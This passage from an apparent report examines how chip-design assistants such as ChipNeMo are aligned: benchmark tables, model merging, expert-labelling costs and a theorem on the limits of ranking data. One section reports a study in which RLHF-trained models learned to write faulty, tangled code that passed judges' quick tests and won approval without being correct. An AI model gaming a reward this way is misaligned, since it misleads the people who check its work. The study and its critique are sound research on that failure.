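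If the attribute model rated an engineer's answer as middling, ChipNeMo may have learned to associate similar answers with middling ratings, so a request for top ratings would steer it towards something else. To improve the ratings, Liu and colleagues suggest starting the attribute model from ChipNeMo instead of Llama 2 and adding rated chip examples to its training data. Adding those examples would require the kind of expert labelling that they had so far done without.

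### Eighty-eight questions for the chatbot

For the chatbot, the team added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant passages and places them before the question. They split about 1,800 internal documents into 67,000 passages of roughly 512 characters, and a small retrieval model picked eight passages for each question. They trained this model on 3,000 examples, each pairing a passage with a question, written by a language model, that the passage answers. It found the right passage about 30% more often than a standard retrieval model.

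Designers wrote 88 test questions with reference answers, and human graders marked the models' answers on a 7-point scale. All the Llama and ChipNeMo models below have 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Alignment | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | RLHF by Meta | 1.81 | 3.86 |
| Llama 2 | SteerLM, general data | 1.99 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's own | 2.84 | 4.52 |
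| ChipNeMo | SFT, general data | 4.68 | 5.06 |
| ChipNeMo | SFT, general and chip data | 4.89 | 5.06 |
| ChipNeMo | SteerLM, general data | 5.12 | 5.68 |
| ChipNeMo | SteerLM, general and chip data | 4.80 | 5.26 |

Liu and colleagues list among their main findings that SteerLM improved the chatbot's score by 0.62 points over SFT. This compares two models that used retrieval and were aligned without chip examples, with SteerLM scoring 5.68 and SFT 5.06. The table allows three other comparisons. SteerLM led by 0.44 with general data and no retrieval, and by 0.20 with chip data and retrieval, but trailed by 0.09 with chip data and no retrieval. The 0.62 gain is the largest of the four differences, which average about 0.29.

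The two methods also used different data. The SFT model trained for one pass on 128,000 examples from several collections, whereas the SteerLM model trained for two passes on 56,000 examples from OASST alone. Dong and colleagues say that fine-tuning on academic datasets typically makes a model's answers short and robotic. Two of the collections in the SFT mixture, FLAN and P3, consist largely of academic datasets, so OASST might have produced a more pleasant chatbot under either method. A fair test would apply ordinary SFT to the same OASST data for two passes, but Liu's table has no such model.

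With 88 questions, chance could also explain some of the gaps between models. The table gives no margins of error, but if the gap between two models' marks on a single question had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 2/√88, or about 0.21. A lead of 0.62 would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but a lead of 0.20 easily could. SteerLM with general data probably did make a better chatbot, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

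Pretraining on NVIDIA's files had a much clearer effect. When Llama 2 and ChipNeMo were both aligned with SteerLM on general data, ChipNeMo scored 3.13 points higher without retrieval and 2.22 points higher with it. Llama 2 Chat, which had full RLHF but no chip pretraining, scored lowest of all without retrieval.

Adding the chip examples to SFT raised the chatbot's score by only 0.21 points without retrieval and left it unchanged with retrieval, while adding them to SteerLM lowered the score in both cases. Liu and colleagues blame a poor fit between the chip examples and the SteerLM rating system. Repetition may also have contributed, since the SteerLM model trained on the chip examples twice and the team had already seen overfitting in SFT after more than one pass. The headline score of 6.0 out of 7 came from the version without chip examples, on the questions for which retrieval had found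 the right passage.

### Scripts and bug reports

The examples helped far more with scripts. The team tested two tools, an in-house NVIDIA tool controlled through Python and a timing tool with commands in Tcl, a scripting language common in chip design. Easy and medium tasks needed one to four lines of code, and a program could check the result. The percentages below show how often at least one of five attempts was right.

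| Model | Python easy (146 tasks) | Python medium (28) | Python hard (25) | Tcl easy (708) | Tcl medium (27) | Tcl hard (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 20% | 52% | 1.1 |
| ChipNeMo, SteerLM, general data | 19% | 11% | 1.4 | 29% | 52% | 2.4 |
| ChipNeMo, SteerLM, with chip data | 49% | 32% | 3.6 | 45% | 56% | 2.9 |
| The same with retrieval | 77% | 36% | 2.3 | 84% | 85% | 0.8 |
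| ChipNeMo, SFT, with chip data | 61% | 29% | 3.4 | 27% | 74% | 1.9 |

Liu and colleagues report that the chip examples improved script writing by 18%. That matches the average percentage-point gain between the second and third rows on the automatic tests. Some of the relative gains are much larger, since the success rate on easy Python tasks more than doubled. A few hundred examples can evidently teach a model how to present a script for a tool already covered in its training data.

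The hard tasks came from engineers' real work and involved several commands and the relations between parts of a layout. The team found them too difficult to check automatically with the models then available, so engineers scored each script from 0 to 10. The best average was 3.6. SteerLM did somewhat better than SFT on these 50 tasks, although SFT did better on two of the four automatic tests. Retrieval greatly improved the easy scripts but made the hard ones worse, which the automatic tests would have missed.

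The chip examples did not clearly help with bug reports. Participants rated summaries of 30 long reports and recommendations of who should handle each bug. Nearly half of NVIDIA's examples concerned this work, yet adding them to SteerLM hardly changed the ratings for the summaries and lowered those for the recommendations from 5.45 to 4.27 out of 7. GPT-4 scored 6 or more for both the summaries and the recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest that summarising needs less specialised knowledge than the other tasks.

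ChipNeMo beat GPT-4 on the chatbot questions and most of the script tests, but these results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 also could not have learned the commands of a tool that existed only inside NVIDIA.

### ChipAlign: borrowing alignment from a chat model

ChipNeMo had knowledge about chips but followed instructions poorly. For example, it might answer from memory even when an engineer told it to use only the passages provided. IFEval is a public test of 541 prompts with instructions such as "list exactly ten names". Under strict marking, ChipNeMo followed every instruction in 27.9% of the prompts, compared with 43.2% for Llama 2 Chat.

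More instruction data would help, but developers often keep their best datasets private, even when they publish the model. Meta had published the parameters of Llama 2 Chat, though, and *ChipAlign* (Deng, Bai and Ren, 2024) used model merging to combine them with ChipNeMo's parameters by arithmetic, without any training. Merging works here because both models are based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so each matrix (table of numbers) in one has a counterpart of the same size in the other.

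ChipAlign first divides each matrix W by its length ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two resulting matrices, written W̄, are points on a sphere of radius 1 in a space with a great many dimensions. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points along a surface, like a long-distance flight path on a globe. The merged matrix lies on the geodesic between them:

W̄_merged = [sin(λΘ)/sin Θ] · W̄_chip + [sin((1−λ)Θ)/sin Θ] · W̄_chat

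Here Θ is the angle between the two points, and λ says how far along the path to go, from 0 for the chat model to 1 for the chip model. A last step restores a suitable length:

W_merged = ‖W_chip‖^λ · ‖W_chat‖^(1−λ) · W̄_merged

With an angle of 60 degrees and λ = 0.6, the formula adds 0.68 of the chip matrix to 0.47 of the chat matrix, and the result still has length 1. An ordinary weighted average, with 0.6 of the chip matrix and 0.4 of the chat matrix, would have length 0.87. When the angle is small, the two methods give nearly the same result.

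Deng and colleagues used λ = 0.6, and the merge took 43 minutes on a 48-core CPU. They tested the merged model on IFEval and on 39 practical questions from NVIDIA's hardware engineers. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100.

| Model | IFEval, strict | Chip questions, asked singly | Chip questions with follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 43.2% | 57.00 | 30.25 |
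| ChipNeMo | 27.9% | 66.75 | 54.50 |
| Merged model | 54.3% | 74.25 | 62.75 |

The merged model followed instructions better than either of the two models it combined. Deng and colleagues think ChipNeMo's SteerLM training had given it some instruction-following skill that complemented the chat model's. On multiple-choice questions about scripts, bugs and circuits, the merged model did about as well as ChipNeMo. In one example, an engineer asked how to build a specific part of a project. Both original models gave commands that the supplied passages did not support, while the merged model gave the documented one.

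The gain on NVIDIA's own questions is less certain because there were only 39 questions on four topics, and no engineer graded the answers. In the version with follow-up questions, the verification score rose from 33.25 to 79.25 while the build-process score fell from 81.75 to 75.00, so a few questions could account for much of the average gain.

It is also unclear how much the geometry contributes. Deng and colleagues compared ChipAlign with other merging methods on 90 questions about OpenROAD, an open-source design tool, and scored the answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. With Llama 3 as the base model, plain averaging raised the score from 0.342 to 0.365 and ChipAlign raised it to 0.383. With Qwen 1.5, plain averaging achieved only about a quarter of ChipAlign's gain. But ChipAlign used λ = 0.6, the value that worked best on this same benchmark, which gives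 it some advantage over an equal-weight average.

Human preferences therefore shaped the merged model through Llama 2 Chat, but Meta had gathered them to train a general assistant, so they offer little guidance on which of two circuits is better. The method also requires a chat model with public parameters and the same architecture as the chip-design model.

### Assistants of 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts of NVIDIA's assistants describe their training data in more detail than their alignment. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, discussed the assistants at its GTC conference in 2026. According to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*, NVIDIA trained Chip Nemo and a companion model, Bug Nemo, on its proprietary data and code. Huy Đức's *AI có thể rút ngắn 10 tháng làm việc của kỹ sư* reports that Dally compared Chip Nemo to a patient mentor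 for junior designers and said that AI was still far from designing a whole graphics processor on request. Neither article mentions who judged the models' answers or whether anyone ranked them. Even the abstract of *ChipNeMo* on NVIDIA's research website omits SteerLM, though it lists supervised fine-tuning.

Dally also described NVCell, a reinforcement-learning program that adapts Nvidia's library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard circuit cells to a new manufacturing process. PC Gamer's *AI is Nvidia's best buddy when it comes to designing its GPUs* quotes him as saying that this used to take eight people ten months and now takes one night on one GPU. Dally judges the cells by size, power and delay, which a program can calculate, but there is no such measure for the explanations ChipNeMo gives a junior designer.

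IBM has disclosed more in *Customizing a Large Language Model for VHDL Design of High-Performance Microprocessors* (Dupuis, Nair and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant that explains code in VHDL, a hardware description language IBM uses for its processors. The team worked inside a closed part of IBM's cloud to protect the designs. They ruled out large-scale labelling because the company had too few experts to label or check big datasets. Even getting experts to help took some effort, and in the acknowledgements the team thanks a colleague for using "all his charm and wiles" on them.

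IBM's training method resembles NVIDIA's. The team continued pretraining a 20-billion-parameter model on internal code and documents, mixed with some of the model's original training data (40% of the text) to preserve its general skills. Then they fine-tuned it on 1.1 million documents from datasets chosen to improve instruction following. They report using no rankings by chip engineers in training. To test the models, experts chose or wrote 80 pieces of code with reference explanations, and rated the models' explanations on a 5-point scale. Continued pretraining raised the experts' score from 43% to 69%, where 100% means full marks.

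The experts could not evaluate new models as quickly as they appeared, so the team had a language model compare each explanation with the expert's reference. Its average scores for six models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the experts' averages. On individual questions the correlation was only about 0.55, which Dupuis and colleagues think may reflect inconsistency among the experts. Such a judge can help choose between models, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of two explanations is better, as preference training requires.

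IBM reports a final score of 71%, which is not directly comparable with the 69% because the two figures come from different graders. The language model that gave the 71% had given the pretrained version 62%, so fine-tuning added nine points. The team also tried geodesic merging with a general chat version of their model. This reached 67%, more than half the improvement, after ten minutes on two GPUs, while full fine-tuning took 18 hours on 32 GPUs.

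A newer general model with 14 billion parameters then scored 85% on the same test without any training on IBM's files. This is a good reason not to assume that ChipNeMo's wins over GPT-4 would hold against newer general models. Internal data may still be useful for other tasks, because this test supplied the VHDL code to be explained, while a private tool's commands appear in no public text.

IBM has since given its designers the fine-tuned assistant and asked them to mark each explanation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and to comment. Fewer than half of those who try the tool give useful feedback. About 70% of the votes are positive. The team has so far used the written comments to improve the prompt and has not changed the model.

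## The market for expert judgement: what specialist rankings cost and miss

NVIDIA and IBM trained their chip assistants without rankings from their own engineers. Several developers of general models instead pay professionals by the hour to write tasks for models and grade the answers. They often hire through brokers. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco company that started as a recruitment platform and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic.

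### Doctors, lawyers and social workers

Mercor's AI-training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. A psychiatry expert can earn up to $350 an hour for designing clinical scenarios and checking a model's answers against medical standards, while a generalist who looks for errors in AI search results earns $50. Mercor hires most in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*).

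Hourly pay for AI training varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400. The average AI trainer earns $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on Mercor's survey of salary websites. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks listings across platforms, gives a median of $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents in early December 2026. For this kind of work, the platform Invisible advertised a median of $37, and AfterQuery advertised $114.

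Much of the work is writing tasks and grading answers rather than ranking them. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who earns as much from 20 hours a week on Mercor as from 40 hours in her regular job. She is on a team of 40 that writes tasks based on invented cases. In one task, the model has to write a pupil's developmental history from interview notes, school records and a medical report. A separate team reviews the model's answers. Gold reports that Mercor's experts grade answers with a rubric they write after consulting others in their field.

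It is unclear how many experts Mercor has. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims more than five million in its network. The messaging company Slack says in a customer story that about 60,000 work each week. Mercor says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the news site bianet, and 1% to 2% of five million is 50,000 to 100,000. The five million figure therefore probably includes most people who have ever signed up.

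### Listings for chip engineers

Mercor also recruits chip engineers. Its advertisement *ASIC/SoC Design & Verification Engineer* offers $70 to $100 an hour to join a team at a leading AI laboratory. (An ASIC is a chip made for one particular use, and an SoC puts a whole system on one chip.) According to a job board's copy of the advertisement, titled *ASIC Design Engineer*, the engineers invent realistic problems from their own experience, write a reference circuit and testbenches, then run AI models on the problems and analyse the results.

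Three other listings, all from Mercor, pay more. *Electrical Engineering Expert (Semiconductor / ASIC / RFIC)* offers $100 an hour. *RTL Design Engineer* offers $100 to $175 an hour for a 40-hour week and requires three to ten years' experience in designing or verifying circuits. *Expert Hardware / RTL Engineer* pays $110 to $190 an hour for reviewing code in working repositories, running automatic checks and explaining each judgement in writing.

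These rates are mostly near or above Mercor's average but well below what a psychiatrist can get, so laboratories don't seem to be competing fiercely for people who can read Verilog. That could mean there are enough such people, or that the laboratories want only a few. The duties also suggest that laboratories are paying for work that is more reusable than rankings. Once an engineer has written a problem and a testbench, a computer can use them to grade thousands of attempts, whereas a ranking covers only the answers the engineer compared.

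### What 33,000 rankings would cost

Suppose a laboratory wanted about 33,000 rankings of chip-design work, as many as InstructGPT's labellers produced for chat, and paid Mercor's average of $105 an hour.

| Rankings | Time for each | Judges for each | Total hours | Pay at $105 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 5 minutes | 1 | 2,750 | $290,000 |
| 33,000 | 2 hours | 1 | 66,000 | $6.9 million |
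| 33,000 | 2 hours | 3 | 198,000 | $20.8 million |
| 2,000 | 2 hours | 1 | 4,000 | $420,000 |

The hourly rate is a reported average, and 33,000 is the size of a real dataset. The times and the number of judges are assumptions. Five minutes might be enough to compare a few short answers. Two hours gives an engineer time to read two long agent runs, open the files and simulate both designs. The last row uses the rough minimum number of comparisons from Gao and colleagues' experiment, though chip design could need far more.

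The actual bill would probably be higher. At $190 an hour, the top rate in Mercor's chip listings, 66,000 hours would cost $12.5 million. Mercor also takes a share of what clients pay. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If the two figures are from about the same time, experts receive roughly 73% of what clients pay, so $6.9 million in wages would mean a bill of about $9.5 million.

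Even so, $6.9 million is less than Mercor pays out in two days, so a leading AI laboratory could afford it. A chip company would find its engineers' time harder to spare than the money. At 2,000 working hours a year, 66,000 hours would occupy 33 engineers full time for a year. IBM had trouble getting its experts to write and grade explanations for just 80 pieces of code.

### One judgement for hundreds of steps

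Higher pay can attract more qualified engineers and buy more of the hours they need to read long runs. It can also fund checking results with tools, although each judge then needs a working simulator, the design files and time to wait for the results. Higher pay does much less to solve the credit assignment problem, working out which steps in a run deserve credit or blame for its result.

Christiano and colleagues' formula for robot clips, applied to two runs by an agent, gives

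P(run a beats run b) = σ(sum of step scores in a − sum of step scores in b)

Suppose runs a and b each have 200 steps, and the engineer prefers a because of a single bad edit at step 40 of b. This preference indicates only that a's total score should be higher, and lowering the score of any of b's steps would fit it equally well. The reward model can learn that step 40 was at fault only from many other comparisons in which similar edits lead to bad results and the other steps vary.

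A rough calculation shows how many judgements this might take. Suppose a certain choice, such as simulating the old design before editing it, raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 60%. With n graded runs that include the choice and n that don't, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n) = 0.7/√n

n must be 196 for the 10-point difference to be twice the standard error, so an engineer would have to grade 392 runs. At an hour each, grading them would cost about $41,000. The same runs can also provide evidence about other choices, so the engineer doesn't have to grade a new set for every step. But an agent working on real designs may seldom face exactly the same choice twice.

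Engineers could grade each step instead. At a minute per step, a run of 200 steps would take more than three hours, and some steps are hard to judge by themselves. Opening a file can look like a waste of time until it reveals the cause of the bug twenty turns later. Christiano's judges had an easier job because they could see from a short clip whether a simulated robot was moving well.

Labels also go out of date. If an engineer prefers script A to script B and the next version of the design tool drops a command that A uses, a model trained on the old ranking learns to write a script that no longer runs. Someone then has to find the affected rankings and redo them.

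Better models can make expert work obsolete too. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. In Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor says the model learned from her corrections so fast that it needed less of her help within a few weeks. Her experience suggests that some specialised skills take far fewer than 33,000 judgements to teach.

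### How far specialists agree

NVIDIA has bought specialist rankings on a large scale, though not for circuits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of chat answers, made by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Judges of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people independently compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

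To measure agreement, the team used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 over the whole dataset and 0.897 for code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighting squares the distance between two judgements, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

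However, the team calculated the agreement figure after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair of answers, they kept only the three judgements that were closest together, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering contributed to the high agreement, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, and a chip company can't use it to estimate how often its engineers would disagree.

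The filtering could also discard the best judgement. For example, five engineers might compare two versions of the counter with the reset. Four prefer the version with neater comments and give it a 2. The fifth notices that that version's reset is wrong and gives −3. The rule would keep three of the 2s and discard the −3, so the training data would show unanimous support for the faulty circuit. This example is invented, but the instructions for judging code did ask people to consider whether it had enough comments.

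The rankings were still useful. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 percentage points above the best earlier results. Both tests measure whether a model can pick the better answer. For ordinary programming, a company can hire qualified judges by the thousand and get a better reward model. But the code comparisons cover 14 common programming languages, not including Verilog, and 38% are in Python. The answers about code also averaged only about 2,100 characters, far shorter than the record of an agent's run.

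### Approval without correctness

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

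The team recruited 35 people from Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten computing and electronics students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column below covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

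| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot site | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

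The share of correct answers hardly rose in any of the three experiments. In the first, the judges did worse than chance after RLHF.

The programming experiment is the closest to chip design, although its reward did not come directly from people, because the team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another. The verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness, so the judges evidently made some of the same mistakes.

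Wen and colleagues found that the trained model wrote some faulty programs that passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas the faulty programs it wrote before training usually failed the first. The new programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their tests. Judges spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and still made more mistakes. Judges mistook faulty programs for correct ones far less often when the model had been trained on the full set of tests, so the weak reward seems to have caused much of the problem.

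In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs may account for much of the original paper's result. They found that the code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. In one of the question-answering experiments, they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, and training then raised both accuracy and reward.

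This seriously weakens the evidence from the question-answering task. A competent developer would at least show the model the passage, even if a hurried judge couldn't consult a long one. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or retrain the programming model. They found a smaller flaw in the programming task, where the software had cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions. The programming study gives a reason to distrust approval based on a few quick tests. But it had only ten judges, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049), so it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often trained models fool experts.

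Commercial judges may be under more time pressure than those students. bianet interviewed a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and didn't pay her for tasks that ran over. She is one anonymous worker, but other clients have the same incentive, since cutting a task from ten minutes to five reduces its cost from $17.50 to $8.75 at $105 an hour. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor also told the Wall Street Journal that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. Laboratories may therefore be paying expert rates for some judgements made by another model.

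### Knowledge that stays inside a company

High pay has arguably already created a large supply of experts, which counts against the worry about scarcity. Slack says clients often need thousands of experts within hours and that up to 23,000 have worked on a single Mercor project. But Foody says laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has a commercial interest in telling investors that demand is high, so that ratio deserves some caution.

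The supply of expert judgement has probably grown fastest in fields where AI laboratories already test their models. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more questions across 29 public benchmarks. It finds that 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics are covered, but only 19 of 56 in architecture and engineering. Benchmark coverage is an indirect sign of where experts work, and Mercor's chip listings show that the market does reach hardware engineers. An experienced contractor could explain what is wrong with the counter's reset.

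The same contractor could not judge whether a script would work in NVIDIA's in-house design tool without having used the tool. In its now-closed listing *RTL Design Engineers*, Mercor told applicants that the work would involve no confidential information from any employer, client or institution. This protects the engineers and their employers, but it excludes the knowledge that a company's own assistant most needs. For example, only NVIDIA's employees are qualified to judge ChipNeMo's answers about NVIDIA's designs.

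Foody makes a similar distinction, writing that an agent needs to know both how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it, and that it will fail in real use without both. Mercor now offers to work with clients to build tests based on their own working practices. That might suit a chip company, but its engineers would still have to spend time explaining those practices and checking the tests.

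The company would also have to trust an outside firm with its designs. According to bianet, Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 over a security breach at a third party that had exposed recorded job interviews and screenshots of workers' computers. If one of those workers had been reviewing an unreleased processor, a screenshot could have shown part of the design.

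## A theorem on what rankings cannot convey

Suppose a chip company had unlimited rankings from engineers who never made a mistake, never disagreed and always judged the model's latest answers. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that a model trained on those rankings could still be much worse than the best one the company could have trained. This problem is separate from the shortage of labels, so hiring more experts would not solve it.

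This limit arises because rankings are ordinal feedback, which puts answers in order without recording how far apart they are. Numerical (or cardinal) feedback also records the distance. If an engineer prefers a counter with a correct reset to one with a faulty reset, and a neat comment to a clumsy one, rankings record each preference as one win, even if the reset matters far more to the engineer.

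### Requests as voters

Zhao and colleagues assume that pretraining has already given a model a fixed set of abilities, which they call circuits. The model sorts each request into one of a limited number of internal categories, and a rule assigns an ability, or a random mixture of abilities, to each category. Further training can change the sorting and the rule but not the abilities.

To support this picture, they cite findings that base models already show reasoning behaviours, that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and that models learn even from worked solutions that contain errors.

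There are far more possible requests than categories, so the model has to treat many different requests alike. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election. Each request is like a voter whose ballot ranks the abilities by how well they handle that request. Each category is like an electoral district, and the winner is the ability the model learns to use for that category. The election can go wrong even when annotators don't disagree, since a single annotator could fill in all the ballots.

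### The runner-up with the highest total

Suppose a model puts three bug-fixing requests in the same category and must handle them all the same way. It can edit the code immediately (A), rewrite the whole module (B), or simulate the old design before editing it (C). The requests and numbers below are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of an example by Zhao and colleagues. Utility means how good the result is overall.

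| Ability | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, edit at once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B, rewrite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C, simulate first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule. With three candidates, it gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points and C gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that standard RLHF picks the Borda winner in a case like this, so it would train the model to use A.

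C is not the best choice for any request, but it has the highest total because it wastes only a little time on the two easy bugs and almost solves the hard one. A would also win under a rule that counted only first places, or one that selected the ability that beats each of the others on most requests. A rule that selected the ability with the fewest last places would give C, which is the right choice with these utilities.

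If C's utilities change to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the order on every request stays the same, but C's total falls to 1.1 and A becomes the best choice. Any method that uses only the rankings must treat the two cases identically, so it cannot pick the best ability in both.

Rankings would be enough if the model could recognise the third request. It could then use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3.0. But the model often can't tell from a bug report whether the bug is easy.

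### How large the loss can be

Distortion is the highest average utility that training could have achieved, divided by the average utility it did achieve. In the example it is 2.6/2.0 = 1.3. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least proportional to √m, where m is the number of abilities. The proof assumes that requests far outnumber both abilities and categories.

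A simplified calculation with 100 abilities shows where the square root comes from. In it, all requests belong to one category and fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite ability. The training method sets how often each ability is used based on the rankings. At least one of the ten favourites will be used at most a tenth of the time.

Suppose the group with that neglected favourite gets a utility of 1 from it and practically 0 from any other ability. Every other request gets about 0.01 from any ability, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model's average utility is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using the neglected favourite would have given 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, almost six times as much. With 10,000 abilities and 100 groups, the factor is about 51. The full proof also shows that one can choose the groups so that no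 sorting the model could learn separates them well.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which the utilities are as unfavourable to the method as possible. It doesn't indicate how often real tasks come close to that case. The formula also gives no figure for any actual language model, because nobody knows how many abilities such a model has.

The size of the loss also depends on the assumption that abilities are fixed. The loss would shrink if training could improve A until it handled the third request, or teach the model to recognise that request. An agent may also discover partway through a run that a bug is harder than it looked, but only by running a simulation early on, a habit the rankings discouraged.

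### What inconsistent choices reveal

Real judges are inconsistent, and how often they change their choice can show how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is usually used to train reward models, a judge who chooses A over C 52.5% of the time on the first request has a preference gap of log(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1. If the judge chooses C over A 69% of the time on the third request, the gap there is 0.8 in C's favour. These gaps are enough to identify C as the best ability overall.

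Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because it requires knowing in advance exactly how inconsistency relates to strength. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two answers' utilities. Answers with utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then produce the same 90% preference as answers with utilities of 0.009 and 0.001, so developers can't tell from the choices which request matters more. Under this version, the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to m. This result does not cover the exponential version used for InstructGPT's reward model.

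Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, which cannot show how often a judge would choose each. They also note that people would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two preferences would look equally strong. In chip design, the more reliably an engineer spots both bad comments and bad resets, the less their choices show which is worse.

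### Why careful reasoning can lose

Backtracking means stopping partway through a solution to check or redo a step. Zhao and colleagues think it resembles C, because it hurts slightly on easy problems and saves some of the hard ones. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to classify the backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, in its solutions to ten problems. The vast majority of it served no purpose. R1 apparently could not predict when a check would help, so it checked constantly.

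They also damaged two models' reasoning while it was being written, on 25 problems. When they inserted the word "not" every 100 tokens, an ordinary model's accuracy fell from 40% to 28%, while a related reasoning model's stayed at 56%. Deleting characters lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 16 points and the reasoning model's by 8. But inserting "meow" lowered both by 12 points, so the evidence that reasoning models tolerate such damage better is mixed.

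To see how rankings would treat backtracking, the team generated answers to at most 50 mathematics and reasoning problems from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. They paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro which was better. The table shows how often it preferred the direct answer, then how often it preferred the one that backtracked.

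| Answers compared | Instructions to the judge | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Modelled on InstructGPT's | 52% / 41% | 78% / 22% |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | Brief | 70% / 30% | 94% / 6% |
| Shortest of each | Modelled on InstructGPT's | 56% / 44% | 72% / 28% |
| Shortest of each | Brief | 70% / 30% | 78% / 22% |

The judge preferred the direct answer in every row, though only by small margins on LiveBench when it had the longer instructions. Length probably explains part of the 94% figure, because the preference fell to 78% when the team used the shortest answer of each kind. The judge was a language model, and people might choose differently.

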